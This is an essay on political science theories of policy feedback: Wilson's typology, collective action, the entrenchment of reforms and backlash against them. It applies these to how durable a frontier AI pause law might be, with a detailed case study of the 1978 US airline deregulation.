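# Policy feedback and the durability of reforms that impose concentrated costs, with an application to a frontier AI pause

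## Who pays, who gains, and what can happen to a law after it passes

Policy feedback is the effect a law has on later politics by changing resources, beliefs and institutions. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some laws outlive the governments that passed them while others disappear within a few years. The question is hardest for reforms with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. The losses from these reforms fall on a few parties, each of which loses enough to make organising worthwhile, while the gains are spread over so many people that each has little reason to act to keep them. Pollution limits and product safety rules are familiar examples. A frontier AI pause, meaning a binding halt or ceiling on developing AI systems more capable than any that exist today, appears to be another.

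### Four kinds of politics

The usual way of sorting laws by who pays and who gains comes from James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist. He sketched it in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973) and developed it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). According to Contemporary Thinkers' online guide to the later book, he sent students out to study government agencies and test economists' theories of how regulators behave. He was chiefly interested in testing capture theory, the claim that agencies come to serve the industries they regulate, which he thought was misguided.

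Wilson classified proposals by whether their costs fall on a small, identifiable group or on nearly everyone, and whether their benefits go to a small group or to nearly everyone. This gives four categories, each with its own kind of politics.

| | Costs spread widely | Costs concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread widely** | Majoritarian politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Benefits concentrated** | Client politics | Interest-group politics |

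*The Study of American Government* (2017), a chapter from the textbook long associated with Wilson, gives an example of each type of politics. Farm price supports are client politics because farmers gain substantially, while shoppers pay through taxes and food prices without knowing how much. A law requiring companies to give 60 days' notice before closing a plant produced interest-group politics because labour unions and employers both had enough at stake to fight over it. Social Security, the American public pension, is majoritarian. Almost everyone who works pays in and almost everyone eventually collects, so the arguments concern cost and ideology more than the claims of rival lobbies. Safety and antipollution rules for cars are entrepreneurial because the public gains in health and safety while the manufacturers pay, at least at first.

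A proposal's cell in Wilson's scheme indicates which coalitions are likely to form around it. The cell does not determine who wins, and clients can fail and entrepreneurs succeed.

### Why the few organise and the many do not

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a law takes $1 billion from five firms and gives it to 300 million people. Each firm loses $200 million, and each person gains about $3.33. A firm comes out far ahead if it spends $10 million on lobbyists to save $200 million, while a citizen who takes an afternoon to write to a legislator gives up time worth more than $3.33. The citizen also gets the $3.33 whether or not they write. This free-rider problem grows with the size of the group, because one missing letter among millions changes nothing and nobody notices who failed to send it.

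Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put a closely related argument by the economist George Stigler into mathematical form. In simplified notation, the net gain to each member of a group is

g = (T − K − C(n)) / n

where T is the total sum that the group stands to win, n is the number of members, K is what they spend on campaigns and lobbying to soften opposition, and C(n) is the cost of organising them. The higher g is, the likelier a member is to give a politician support. Take the five firms, and count the loss they avoid by blocking the law as their prize. If they spend $50 million on lobbying and $5 million on organising themselves, each still comes out $189 million ahead. For the 300 million, an organising cost of only $4 a head makes g negative before anyone has paid for a single advertisement. Peltzman adds the cost of information, which a voter with a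 tiny stake has no reason to bear.

In the same model, a politician who wants the largest possible majority will not give the small group everything it asks for, because each further concession provokes some opposition from the people who pay for it. The politician stops when one more dollar of favour would lose as much support as it gains. Organised losers should therefore expect partial relief more often than everything they want, and less relief when everyone else is watching closely.

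Taken alone, Olson's logic predicts fewer public-interest laws than governments have passed. Coglianese and Kagan (2007), in *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, accept that industry's interests usually carry more weight at the margin, but they point to the many consumer, environmental, worker-safety and civil-rights rules that governments passed at industry's expense in the later twentieth century. Diffuse beneficiaries also sometimes organised. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, attributes the survival of American environmental groups to what Wilson called purposive incentives, meaning that members send small sums and staff work for low pay because they believe in the cause. Even so, in a directory of Washington lobbying organisations for 2006, tabulated in *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text on political analysis, corporations made up 36 per cent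 of the entries, trade and other business associations another 11 per cent, and public-interest groups 4 per cent.

### How entrepreneurial measures pass

A shock often makes it possible to pass a law that imposes concentrated costs. In 1977 toxic waste from a chemical dump at Love Canal, near Buffalo, New York, leaked into the gardens of nearby homes, and residents had to leave. Few legislators had worried much about hazardous waste before then. In 1980 Congress created Superfund, a programme to make industries clean up their waste sites, and funded it with special taxes on oil and chemical companies that had until then received tax breaks.

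Someone has to turn public alarm into a majority, and Wilson called this category "entrepreneurial politics" after the people who do it. A policy entrepreneur, inside or outside government, assembles votes on behalf of people who are not organised. The best-known American example is the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose method Melnick describes using an account by the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold. Without organising consumers, which would have been nearly impossible, Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer. Newspapers printed the labels, and election challengers used them. After he had roused the public a few times, the threat of doing it again was enough to worry some legislators. Environmental groups copied him by listing the legislators with the worst records as the "Dirty Dozen".

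A crisis helps, but Congress has acted without one. In 1966 it imposed safety standards on cars even though, according to *The Study of American Government*, there was no mass demand for the standards and the long-run trend in road deaths was downward.

Experimental evidence supports the link between scandal and public opinion. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a survey experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The researchers recorded respondents' views in one wave and, in a later wave, assigned people to read real news coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of Facebook users. In all four countries, the coverage raised support for regulating technology companies and made the issue matter more to respondents. Anger accounted for part of the change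 in their views. People who came to care more about the issue were also more willing to act on it politically. The experiment cannot show how long the anger lasts or whether a legislature would respond.

Scandals do not always unite the public. After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a survey cited in Prospect found that 31 per cent of Democrats but only 14 per cent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. The Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* describes public outrage's record of changing policy as mixed, especially in the United States.

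*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) summarises Wilson's 1974 argument that supporters of an entrepreneurial bill build it around an evil, preferably one with a corporate name attached. On this account, they have little reason to seek terms the affected industry could accept, because the bill would lose its moral appeal if they compromised. When such a bill passes, the losers have never agreed to it.

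### Why the advantage fades

Advocates rely mainly on public attention, which does not last. *The Study of American Government* reports that coverage of new safety standards in *The New York Times* peaked at about the time the bill passed. The obvious tactic for opponents before a vote is therefore to delay it by asking for more study until interest drops. After a vote, they need only wait. Marver Bernstein's 1955 study of American regulatory commissions, as summarised by Melnick, describes what happens next. A burst of public agitation creates an agency with a crusading spirit. The public and the politicians then turn to other things, and the agency, left to face opposition without their support, gradually settles into good relations with the firms it regulates.

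Passing a law also changes the choice legislators face. Gustavsson noticed that a policy's costs and benefits depend on the starting point. Compared with having no income tax, a steep Swedish tax on high earners takes from the few and gives to the many. But when the proposal is to cut one bracket's rate from 65 to 60 per cent, the politicians involved see a benefit for a few people at the majority's expense. The same shift follows for any entrepreneurial law. Once it is in force, the choice is whether to loosen it, which would give a few firms a large gain and everyone else a small loss. Lobbies do best under this arrangement, known as client politics.

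The difficulty of legislating helps protect a law once it has passed. American institutions give a determined minority many chances to block a bill, and a law's defenders can use those chances to block its repeal. Opponents then have good reason to work through channels that need no new statute, such as agency budgets, enforcement practice and the courts.

Wilson was less pessimistic than Bernstein. In his 1973 book, as Gustavsson reports, he distinguished adopting a new policy from amending an existing one, and he held that people soon take most new government powers for granted and stop arguing about whether government should have them. The environmental laws of the 1970s partly support his view. Their drafters knew Bernstein's theory and tried to defeat it with detailed rules, strict deadlines, close judicial review and a right for citizens to sue. Melnick cites a range of studies that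 found the Environmental Protection Agency stayed adversarial towards industry and its rules grew stricter over time. He attributes this partly to the drafting and partly to the politics of the period, when power in Congress had moved to subcommittees, judges had become more active, different parties often held Congress and the presidency, and reporters were more hostile to authority after Vietnam and Watergate. Similar clauses might therefore achieve less in another country or decade.

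### Four ways for a law to end

The most direct way to undo a law is to repeal it, as Congress did with the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which had raised premiums for better-off pensioners to pay for wider health cover.

An amendment changes a law's text while the law remains in force, and it can strengthen the law as well as weaken it. In 1977, for example, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require scrubbers, the equipment that removes sulphur from power-station smoke.

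A law erodes when it loses its effect without being repealed. The legislature grants exceptions or removes burdensome provisions by amendment, the treasury underfunds the agency, or inspectors stop pressing for compliance. Bernstein's ageing commissions are an example. Erosion is the hardest ending to detect because the statute book may look the same throughout and a count of repeals will miss it.

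A law lapses when it carries an expiry date and nobody renews it. The Superfund taxes on oil and chemical companies ended this way in 1995, although the clean-up programme continued. Opponents of an expiring law only have to block its renewal instead of passing a repeal, while its defenders must find a new majority.

Durability means how much of its main effect a law keeps over time. Remaining in force is a weak sign of durability. Superfund, for example, was still in force a dozen years after it began, but the government had cleaned up only a few of the 1,300 sites on its initial list.

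A law's durability is also separate from its merit. American sugar subsidies have lasted because growers defend them tirelessly and consumers hardly notice the higher price, but that doesn't make them good policy. The scrubber requirement was backed by eastern producers of high-sulphur coal as well as environmentalists. A well-known study by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, which Melnick cites, judged it worse for both the economy and the environment than the obvious alternatives. The coal producers' support gave the rule a broader coalition than environmentalists could have supplied alone, but it also made the rule worse.

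### A frontier AI pause as an entrepreneurial case

Under the definition given at the start, a frontier AI pause must be binding. A voluntary stop does not count, because a company that chooses to stop a training run can also choose to restart it. A pause could halt work completely or allow it to continue below some level of capability. It could have a fixed term, which would expose it to lapse, or run until a legislature or regulator lifts it, which would expose it more to repeal and erosion. The definition leaves open whether such a law would be wise.

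No study of past regulation deals directly with an AI pause, so placing one in Wilson's scheme requires inference. At first sight it belongs with the car safety rules. The most visible costs would fall on the few companies that build the most capable systems and on their investors and suppliers. The intended benefit, a lower risk of serious harm from such systems, would reach almost everyone in small or uncertain amounts. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* notes that future victims of gun violence cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are. The people a pause might spare could not organise for the same reason, and if it worked they would never learn that it had spared them.

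### Can anyone fill in the cells in advance?

The main criticism of Wilson's typology is that it explains political fights by the distribution of costs and benefits, which those fights partly determine. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* drops his distinction for this reason and sorts issues by whether each side has an effective organisation. By this account, unorganised supporters who face organised opponents usually lose, and their best hope is to turn the contest into interest-group politics. Advocates of freer trade have done this by recruiting exporters, who stand to gain, against the protected firms. The legal scholar Peter Schuck raised a different difficulty, that quite often nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs and who will gain. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, calls this difficulty crucial.

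Wilson's scheme allows for much of this. *The Study of American Government* defines a cost as a burden that people must bear or believe they must, and it labels both sides of the four-cell table "perceived". People may think that carmakers pay for emission controls when buyers pay through higher prices, and the politics will follow that belief. Views about who deserves a benefit change too. Tobacco growers once drew support simply as farmers, but lost some of it when the health risks of smoking became a public worry. Issues can therefore move from one cell to another, as the taxation of oil and chemical companies did when Superfund replaced their tax breaks with special taxes. A large law, such as the 2010 American health reform, can occupy all four cells at once. DeLong notes that in the 1980 book Wilson gave ideas an important role alongside material interests and rejected any single explanation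 of regulatory politics.

This is a fair reply, but it makes the typology less useful for prediction. If beliefs determine which cell a policy falls into, an analyst has to predict what people will believe while both sides try to change it. Supporters of a frontier AI pause would speak of a few rich companies that put everyone else at risk. Opponents would speak of medicines, jobs and growth that everyone else would lose. If people believed them, the costs would seem as diffuse as the benefits, and the politics would be majoritarian. If some organised group came to profit from the pause, the contest would become interest-group politics, with paid advocates on both sides.

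## Theories of how a law creates supporters or opponents

A law can move an issue from one of Wilson's cells to another, because it changes who has money, who organises and what people believe. E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, wrote in his 1935 study of the tariff that "new policies create a new politics". For decades afterwards, most of his colleagues studied laws as the result of political struggle and rarely asked how a law altered the next struggle. When Pierson reviewed the subject in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), researchers had many examples but no common account of how laws reshaped politics. He sorted their findings into two mechanisms. Resource effects come from what a law gives people or takes from them, and interpretive effects come from what people learn from it. Either can act on officials, organised groups or the general public.

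### Resource effects

When a law pays, licenses or protects someone, the recipients have something to lose, which gives them a reason to organise. If the law also brings them members, money or regular access to officials, they can more easily organise and lobby to keep or enlarge the benefit. For example, after Congress first made pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War more generous, veterans organised to demand further increases, and their largest association gained members as the benefits grew.

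Some laws reduce Olson's free-rider problem by giving people a private reason to join a group. In Sweden, unions administered the unemployment insurance funds, so workers had a strong incentive to join. Pierson cites the political scientist Bo Rothstein, who found that union membership rose quickly and settled at higher levels in countries with this design. The American Association of Retired Persons attracted members by selling health insurance, which older Americans needed at first because they had little public cover and later because Medicare, the public programme for older people, left gaps. It became a lobby for the elderly unmatched in other countries.

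A law can also lead the people who lose from it to organise. The regulatory laws that Congress passed in the early 1970s applied to companies in many industries at once. The political scientist David Vogel, whose history of business lobbying Pierson uses, found that executives in unrelated firms became more conscious of their common interests. They founded or revived groups that represented business as a whole, such as the Business Roundtable and the United States Chamber of Commerce. Supporters of regulation therefore faced better-organised opposition after the laws passed than before.

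A programme can give officials staff and experience that later governments can use. In the Depression of the 1930s, Swedish officials who already ran public works could expand them to create jobs. British officials had built an unemployment insurance system and found it easier to extend benefits. Pierson considers the evidence for this kind of feedback the weakest, partly because scholars disagree on what makes a state strong.

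To explain how laws affect the general public, Pierson emphasises lock-in, which occurs when people make commitments that would be expensive to reverse. The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that lock in a technology: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, advantages in doing what others do, and a widespread expectation that one option will win. Pierson argues that laws can create the same conditions. Since 1939, for example, American workers' contributions to Social Security have paid for the pensions of people who have already retired. A move to private savings would force one generation to pay twice, once for its parents' pensions and again for its own. According to Pierson, this problem prevented President Reagan from privatising Social Security, while Margaret Thatcher could shift Britain towards private pensions because its earnings-related scheme had not matured.

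Lock-in can protect a law even when no one campaigns for it, because politicians may stop discussing the alternatives once enough people have arranged their lives around the law. Lock-in is therefore hard to study, since the evidence for it is an absence of conflict. Researchers usually need a comparison such as the British one to detect it.

### Interpretive effects

People also use existing laws to make sense of politics. Officials facing a new problem often adapt a programme they already know, but a programme with a bad reputation can discourage them from trying anything similar. Middle-class reformers in the early twentieth century regarded the Civil War pensions as a patronage scandal, and this helped limit federal social spending until the New Deal. The pensions created both a powerful lobby of recipients and influential opponents of similar programmes.

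Ordinary voters rarely study policy in this way. Pierson takes from R. Douglas Arnold two conditions under which they respond to it, visibility and traceability. Visibility means that they notice an outcome and wonder what caused it. Traceability means that they can connect the outcome to a government decision and the decision to particular politicians. Both depend on a law's design as well as its effects. Voters are more likely to notice a benefit that arrives all at once. They are also more likely to notice effects when the people affected live near one another or share an occupation, because they can compare experiences. A result is harder to trace to a law when more steps separate them. A manufacturer knows how a tariff helps its profits, but a shopper who sees a higher price seldom thinks of trade policy.

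Politicians prefer benefits that are quick and obvious, and costs that are delayed and indirect. Laws with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits tend to have the opposite pattern. The firms that bear the costs know which law to blame, while the people who benefit may not notice.

Pierson wrote that researchers had shown that feedback happens, but not how often or under what conditions. He also doubted that typologies like Wilson's could support a general theory, because one law has several politically relevant features and their effects depend on the parties and institutions around it.

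### What stops a law from gaining support

In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), Patashnik and Zelizer examine cases in which a law fails to create support. They add a third mechanism, institutional supports, meaning public bodies with enough authority and capacity to carry out a law and protect it. They also list what can go wrong when a legislature passes a law and in the years that follow.

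When enacted, a law may offer each group too little to win its support. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. By the time the plan had a majority in Congress, 227 congressional districts were eligible for a share of the same total. No city received enough to make the programme worth fighting for, and it was absorbed into another funding stream a few years later. Delaying benefits does similar damage. The government began to collect the payroll tax for Social Security in 1937 but did not plan to pay retirement benefits until 1942, so at first workers saw only the cost.

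A narrow vote signals that a law may not last, and firms that expect repeal will put off the investments that would have made repeal costly. If the vote also followed party lines, the losing party is a permanent organisation with a reason to keep opposing the law. Patashnik and Zelizer call this last point plausible but acknowledge that systematic data are lacking. They add that support from both parties does not guarantee a law's survival.

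After enactment, supporters may fail to repair defects in a law's design. Congress did repair Social Security. In 1939 it moved the first benefits forward to 1940, made them more generous and extended them to surviving dependants, and in 1950 it improved them again. People may also change their minds about a law. Opponents of the 1988 Medicare catastrophic coverage law persuaded pensioners that they would all pay the highest premium, which was false. If a law was enacted in a crisis, opponents can later argue that the danger has passed. Patashnik and Zelizer expected opponents to make this argument against the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial regulation law Congress passed in 2010 after the banking collapse.

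Some laws never give their beneficiaries a shared identity. The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, treats different people in different ways at different times, so they have less reason to think of themselves as a group. The GI Bill, by contrast, paid for the education of Second World War veterans and left many of them with a strong sense of civic obligation.

Finally, the state may be too weak to enforce the law. The hardest case is Reconstruction, the attempt after the Civil War to secure the rights of formerly enslaved people in the American South. Black southerners won elections and built dense local organisations. After the courts ruled against them and federal troops left, white southerners used violence and new laws to strip Black southerners of political rights. The beneficiaries had much at stake and were well organised, but they could not defend the reform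 without a government willing to enforce it.

### Dismantling and layering

Patashnik and Zelizer emphasize the institutions that a reform leaves in place. A reform can dismantle the institution through which its opponents used to get their way, as Congress did when it closed the Civil Aeronautics Board after deregulating the airlines. It can also layer new rules on top of existing institutions. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many loopholes but did not change how Congress wrote tax bills, and lobbyists used the familiar procedure to get new ones. Layering is far more common because it is easier to pass, but it leaves opponents with officials they know and procedures they have mastered.

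Landy and Levin (2007), in *Creating Competitive Markets*, explain why abolishing an intrusive regulatory agency can be so effective. They compare it to a new technology that breaks up an oligopoly, and call both creative destruction. Old alliances lose their purpose, and firms that profit from the new conditions can form a coalition to defend those conditions. But Landy and Levin studied reforms meant to increase competition, and at least as many of those reforms failed as succeeded. A restrictive law, by contrast, usually needs an agency to enforce it, and that agency gives the regulated firms somewhere new to lobby.

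In Dodd-Frank, for example, Congress set out a framework and left regulators to write most of the detailed rules. In the first quarter of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the law. By September 2013, the agencies had missed 61 per cent of the 280 deadlines for new rules that had passed. Barney Frank, one of the law's two namesakes, had wanted to merge two of the regulators, but the farm lobby's allies in Congress wanted to keep the one that oversaw agricultural commodities. Republicans in Congress also refused large budget increases for the agencies, which is a way to weaken enforcement that the public hardly notices.

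The banks seemed to prefer a diluted law to full repeal, which would have left them in an uncertain political environment. They appeared to want a law that lifted restrictions on their most profitable and riskiest investments but kept enough oversight to protect them politically. Peltzman's model predicts this partial relief.

### Who defends a diffuse benefit

Patashnik and Zelizer argue, in line with Olson's logic, that when a law takes privileges from an organised group for the sake of the general public, its direct beneficiaries will rarely become an effective organised force. Some of these laws still become self-reinforcing, and they give airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act as examples. They argue that this typically happens either because the reform shifts institutions in favour of common interests or because it brings substantial resources to service providers, who then have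 a reason to protect their income.

A company that sells pollution-control equipment has a larger financial stake in emission limits than almost anyone who breathes the air. It also has staff, customers and a trade association. But because it wants to sell equipment, it may defend a rule that requires the equipment even when another rule would give cleaner air for less money. The coal producers who backed scrubbers created a similar problem. Supporters who rely on institutions avoid this conflict of interest, but they must find officials who will keep enforcing the law after public attention fades.

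### Binding later governments

Every law has a commitment problem, because the politicians who pass it may change their minds and will eventually leave office. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast proposed a solution known as deck-stacking, in which the winning coalition writes procedures into the law that will favour its side after the coalition has broken up. The deadlines and citizen lawsuits in the environmental laws of the 1970s fit this description.

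The Affordable Care Act contained an unusually bold example, an Independent Payment Advisory Board that would recommend changes when Medicare spending per person grew too fast. The health secretary had to carry out the recommendations unless Congress passed an alternative, so legislators could not block them by doing nothing. The protection was weaker than it looked. The House changed its own rules to get round a provision meant to speed up debate on the recommendations, and Congress abolished the board in 2018, before it had any members.

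Patashnik and Zelizer accept that a law's initial design can make it more durable, but they find two weaknesses in this theory. First, the losers usually help to write the law and can insert procedures of their own. The financial industry benefited in this way from the discretion that Dodd-Frank gave regulators. Second, the theory treats political preferences as fixed, although coalitions change and people's views shift in response to the law itself. A procedure can slow repeal, but a later majority can usually change the procedure or refuse to fund the agency that relies on it.

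### When a law works against itself

Early research on feedback focused on popular welfare programmes, and so mostly found that policies strengthen their own support. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, treat this as only one of many possible outcomes. Some policies never take hold, and others gradually lose support.

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver use the term self-undermining feedback for processes through which a policy weakens its own support. They describe three such processes. Organised interests may suffer losses they did not foresee when the law passed. Politicians who want a change can appeal to voters' tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. New alternatives may also appear, giving people who are dissatisfied with the law something else to support. European biofuels policy is an example of the first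 process. Farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups initially backed the policy, but some turned against it as they learned more about its effects on land use and food prices. The European Union then reduced its support for biofuels without ending it.

Backlash is a more sudden form of opposition. Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, defines it as mobilisation against a policy, during or after enactment, that weakens the policy's supporters and makes it less likely to become entrenched. People may react to a material loss or because they believe the policy disrespects their values or status. Patashnik considers laws that serve consumers and other scattered groups especially vulnerable to backlash. The eight precautions he recommends to reformers include weakening the institutions that support privileged groups, dividing those groups' interests, winning over some politicians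 from the other party, avoiding needless threats to people's identity, and relying more on taxes that voters hardly notice.

In his later book *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik argues that a sustained backlash needs a motive, the means to organise and opportunities to influence policy. The motive comes mainly from the policy's design. American institutions offer many opportunities, since a group that fails with one set of policymakers can try another. He tested the argument with a catalogue of backlash episodes reported in the *New York Times* between 1960 and 2019, and with case studies, including some of policies that provoked no backlash, such as the savings and loan bailout.

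SoRelle (2025) praises Patashnik's *Countermobilization* in a review but finds its definition of backlash too wide. Existing theories already predict that people who bear concentrated costs will fight back, so she asks what the term adds when an interest group resists losing money. She suggests keeping it for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. In North Carolina, for instance, conservatives mobilised against legal protections for transgender people that did them no material harm. Her objection is strong for reforms with concentrated costs, because Wilson and Olson would predict that a regulated firm will lobby. Even without the label, Patashnik's three conditions help to explain why some losers stay quiet and others keep fighting for years.

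In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Kent Weaver (2020) turn these ideas into a practical tool. They observe that policy analysts usually judge a proposal by its cost-effectiveness and fairness, and that analysts who consider politics tend to ask only whether the proposal can pass. They want analysts to ask also whether it is likely to build or undermine its own support afterwards. Their checklist covers potential sources of political trouble, risk factors and warning signs, and they apply it to the Affordable Care Act. The checklist can alert drafters to dangers they would otherwise miss, but weighing those dangers would require the evidence on frequency that Pierson found missing.

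### What each theory predicts for a law that only prohibits

A frontier AI pause in its simplest form would forbid a profitable activity, pay nobody and create no agency. Scholars developed these theories largely from pensions, health insurance and market reforms, so the predictions below about such a law are inferences.

Resource effects would favour the opponents. The prohibited firms would gain a lot from repeal and would keep whatever money and staff their other business provided. Nobody would receive a payment worth defending. A prohibition can still create winners indirectly if customers switch to a permitted substitute, because its makers would lose sales if the law ended.

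Lock-in would depend on what the firms did while the law was in force. If they sold their equipment, retrained their staff and moved into other products, returning would become expensive and some might stop asking to. If they expected an early repeal and kept everything ready, the law would be as easy to reverse in its fifth year as in its first.

The interpretive effects look unfavourable too. Voters cannot easily notice or trace a harm that has not happened, while the firms can trace their losses to a single decision. However, experience can increase support for a prohibition. Surveys that followed people over time in France, Germany and the Netherlands found that support for smoking bans rose after the bans began. But people notice smoke-free air every time they enter a restaurant, and they don't notice a distant or uncertain risk in the same way.

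On Patashnik and Zelizer's account, the lack of an agency would be a serious weakness. No official would be responsible for detecting violations or answering the firms' arguments, and the legislators and departments that the firms already lobby would remain in place. Their claim about diffuse benefits implies that a prohibition alone lacks institutional change and paid providers, the two usual sources of durability.

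Deck-stacking is an easy way to give a law some protection. For example, drafters could omit an expiry date and let citizens sue violators. These choices would protect the law better against repeal than against erosion, since a hostile government could still grant exceptions or decline to prosecute.

Under the theory of self-undermining feedback, the prohibition may lose support over time as losses spread to customers and suppliers who had not expected them, or as opponents propose a milder rule that gives wavering supporters an alternative. If Patashnik's conditions for backlash are applied, the firms would probably have the motive and means to fight it from the first day, so the outcome would depend heavily on how many opportunities the political system gave them. By SoRelle's narrower test for backlash, their campaign would be ordinary interest-group politics unless it persuaded a wider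 public that the law insulted or demeaned them.

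## Case study: why airline deregulation lasted

In 1978 Congress took a valuable protection away from a small, organised industry to give lower fares to millions of unorganised travellers. By Olson's reasoning, the airlines should have won that protection back. Nearly fifty years later they have not, and no federal agency sets domestic fares or awards domestic routes.

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik (2008) followed airline deregulation and reforms in fields including taxes, farm subsidies and government procurement after they became law. He argues that the reforms that lasted destroyed an existing policy subsystem, meaning the agency, legislators and client groups that had run a field. Those reforms often also set off creative destruction, in which companies with money at stake in the new market replaced those that had depended on the old rules.

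### The regime before 1978

Under the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could operate, where they flew, what they charged and whether they could merge. The industry had wanted this protection during the Depression. According to Borenstein and Rose (2014) in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, the Board let the sixteen existing national airlines keep their routes and admitted no new national airline for the next forty years. An airline that wanted to fly a route already served by another had to show that it would not harm the incumbent. By 1958, a single airline held at least 90 per cent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest city-to-city routes, and two airlines together held that share on another 57.

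The Board approved general fare increases and usually refused discounts. It had no authority over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with the fares it approved. In 1965 the law professor Michael Levine pointed out that Pacific Southwest Airlines flew passengers between Los Angeles and San Francisco for $11.43. The cheapest fare between Boston and Washington, a route only 59 miles longer, was $24.65.

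Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by flying more often, buying newer aircraft and adding comforts, until their costs rose to meet their fares. High fares therefore did not make them unusually profitable. By the early 1970s the average flight was less than half full. Some of the money from high fares went to employees. Studies of pay after 1978 suggest that regulation had raised airline wages by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, and pilots bargained especially well. Small towns benefited too, because the Board rewarded airlines for serving unprofitable places by giving them lucrative routes elsewhere.

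### How the opposition split

The airlines and their unions opposed deregulation. According to the Hoover Institution, the airlines had adapted to the Board and probably feared the unknown. But United, then the largest airline, endorsed deregulation in 1975, complaining that the Board had given it almost no new routes in eight years. The Air Line Pilots Association, whose members had much to lose, employed no full-time lobbyists. One economist has speculated that the unions expected the companies to lobby for them.

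Senator Edward Kennedy took the other side, as a policy entrepreneur of the kind Wilson described. He chaired a minor subcommittee and hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, to run its staff. Their 1975 hearings put the issue on the national agenda. According to the Library of Congress, the subcommittee concluded that a law written amid distrust of competition no longer served the public.

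The Board then began to loosen its own rules. It approved discount fares and more charter flights in 1976 under chairman John Robson, and moved faster after President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to succeed him in 1977. By the time Congress voted, the airlines had lost some of the protection they were defending. The bill passed the Senate by 83 votes to 9 and the House by 363 to 8, according to Wikipedia's *Airline Deregulation Act*.

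### The timetable

The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* removed the Board's powers in stages and then removed the Board.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 24 October 1978 | President Carter signs the Act. Opponents of a new route must now show that it would be against the public interest. |
| January 1979, 1980 and 1981 | Each airline may claim one new route a year and may shield one of its own from such claims. |
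| 31 December 1981 | The Board's control over domestic routes ends. |
| 1 January 1983 | The Board's control over domestic fares ends. |
| 4 October 1984 | The *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* moves the remaining functions to the Department of Transportation. |
| 1 January 1985 | The Board closes. |

The drafters left the Board little room to delay. When an airline claimed its yearly route, the Board had sixty days to issue a certificate and could refuse only if the airline was unfit to fly it. An airline could also take over a route that another was entitled to fly but was not flying. If no more than one other airline was flying the route, the Board had to approve the first qualified applicant within fifteen days.

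The Act also barred states from regulating the fares, routes or services of interstate airlines. Without this clause, airlines that wanted the old protection back could have asked state governments for a local version of it. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety separately.

### How the industry changed

The eleven remaining national airlines and about a dozen smaller regional ones had faced almost no new competitors since 1938. By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined them. Most of the newcomers soon failed or sold themselves to rivals, and 48 airlines, old and new, left the industry between 1984 and 1987. Only two of the companies that began interstate service by 1984, Southwest and America West, survived into the 2010s, the latter under the name of USAir, which it had bought. If the Act had depended on these particular entrants to defend it, it would have been in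 trouble within ten years.

The established airlines changed more permanently. Under the Board, they had mostly flown directly between pairs of cities, because the Board awarded routes one at a time. Once they could choose their own routes, they quickly built hubs, which hardly anyone had predicted. A hub is a large airport where passengers from many smaller cities change planes. It lets an airline fill its aircraft and offer many more destinations, and few airports have room for two airlines' hubs.

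Airlines also invested in systems that would have had little use under fixed fares. They built software to forecast demand for each flight and set how many seats to sell at each price. American Airlines reported in the early 1990s that its system added about $500 million a year, roughly 5 per cent of its revenue. Frequent-flyer schemes tied travellers to an airline's whole network. Fleets later shifted towards regional jets with fewer than 100 seats, which airlines flew 41 times a day in 1997 and 8,805 times a day in 2007, often on routes that had no direct service before.

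Borenstein and Rose describe these changes in economic terms and do not claim that the changes protected the Act politically. That inference rests on Patashnik's theory. A new Board that handed out routes one by one and required simple fares would have made much of this investment worthless, so the airlines that had invested had a reason to oppose creating one. The regional jets came too late to explain why the Act survived its first decade, but the hubs and pricing systems came early enough.

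Many of the airlines that had been comfortable under the Board disappeared. By the end of 2011, six of the 23 airlines from the regulated era still served the domestic market, with a combined share of 59 per cent. Bankruptcy became routine. Of the six airlines that each carried at least 5 per cent of domestic traffic in 2011, only Southwest had never filed for it. Most airlines that filed kept flying or merged with another. Earlier work by Borenstein and Rose found no measurable loss of service at small or large airports when an airline there went bankrupt, while medium-sized airports lost some service, but less than half the bankrupt airline's flights. Shareholders and workers suffered far more than passengers, which may have limited public demand to restore the old system.

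The airlines that survived deregulation no longer had the same interests. Low-cost airlines such as Southwest had much lower operating costs than the older companies and gained market share by undercutting them. The older companies relied on their hubs. When Delta and US Airways wanted to trade landing rights in 2011, the Federal Aviation Administration made them give up two dozen of those rights, for which low-fare airlines bid about $90 million. Such disputes over access to particular airports give the two sides little reason to campaign together for a return to controlled fares.

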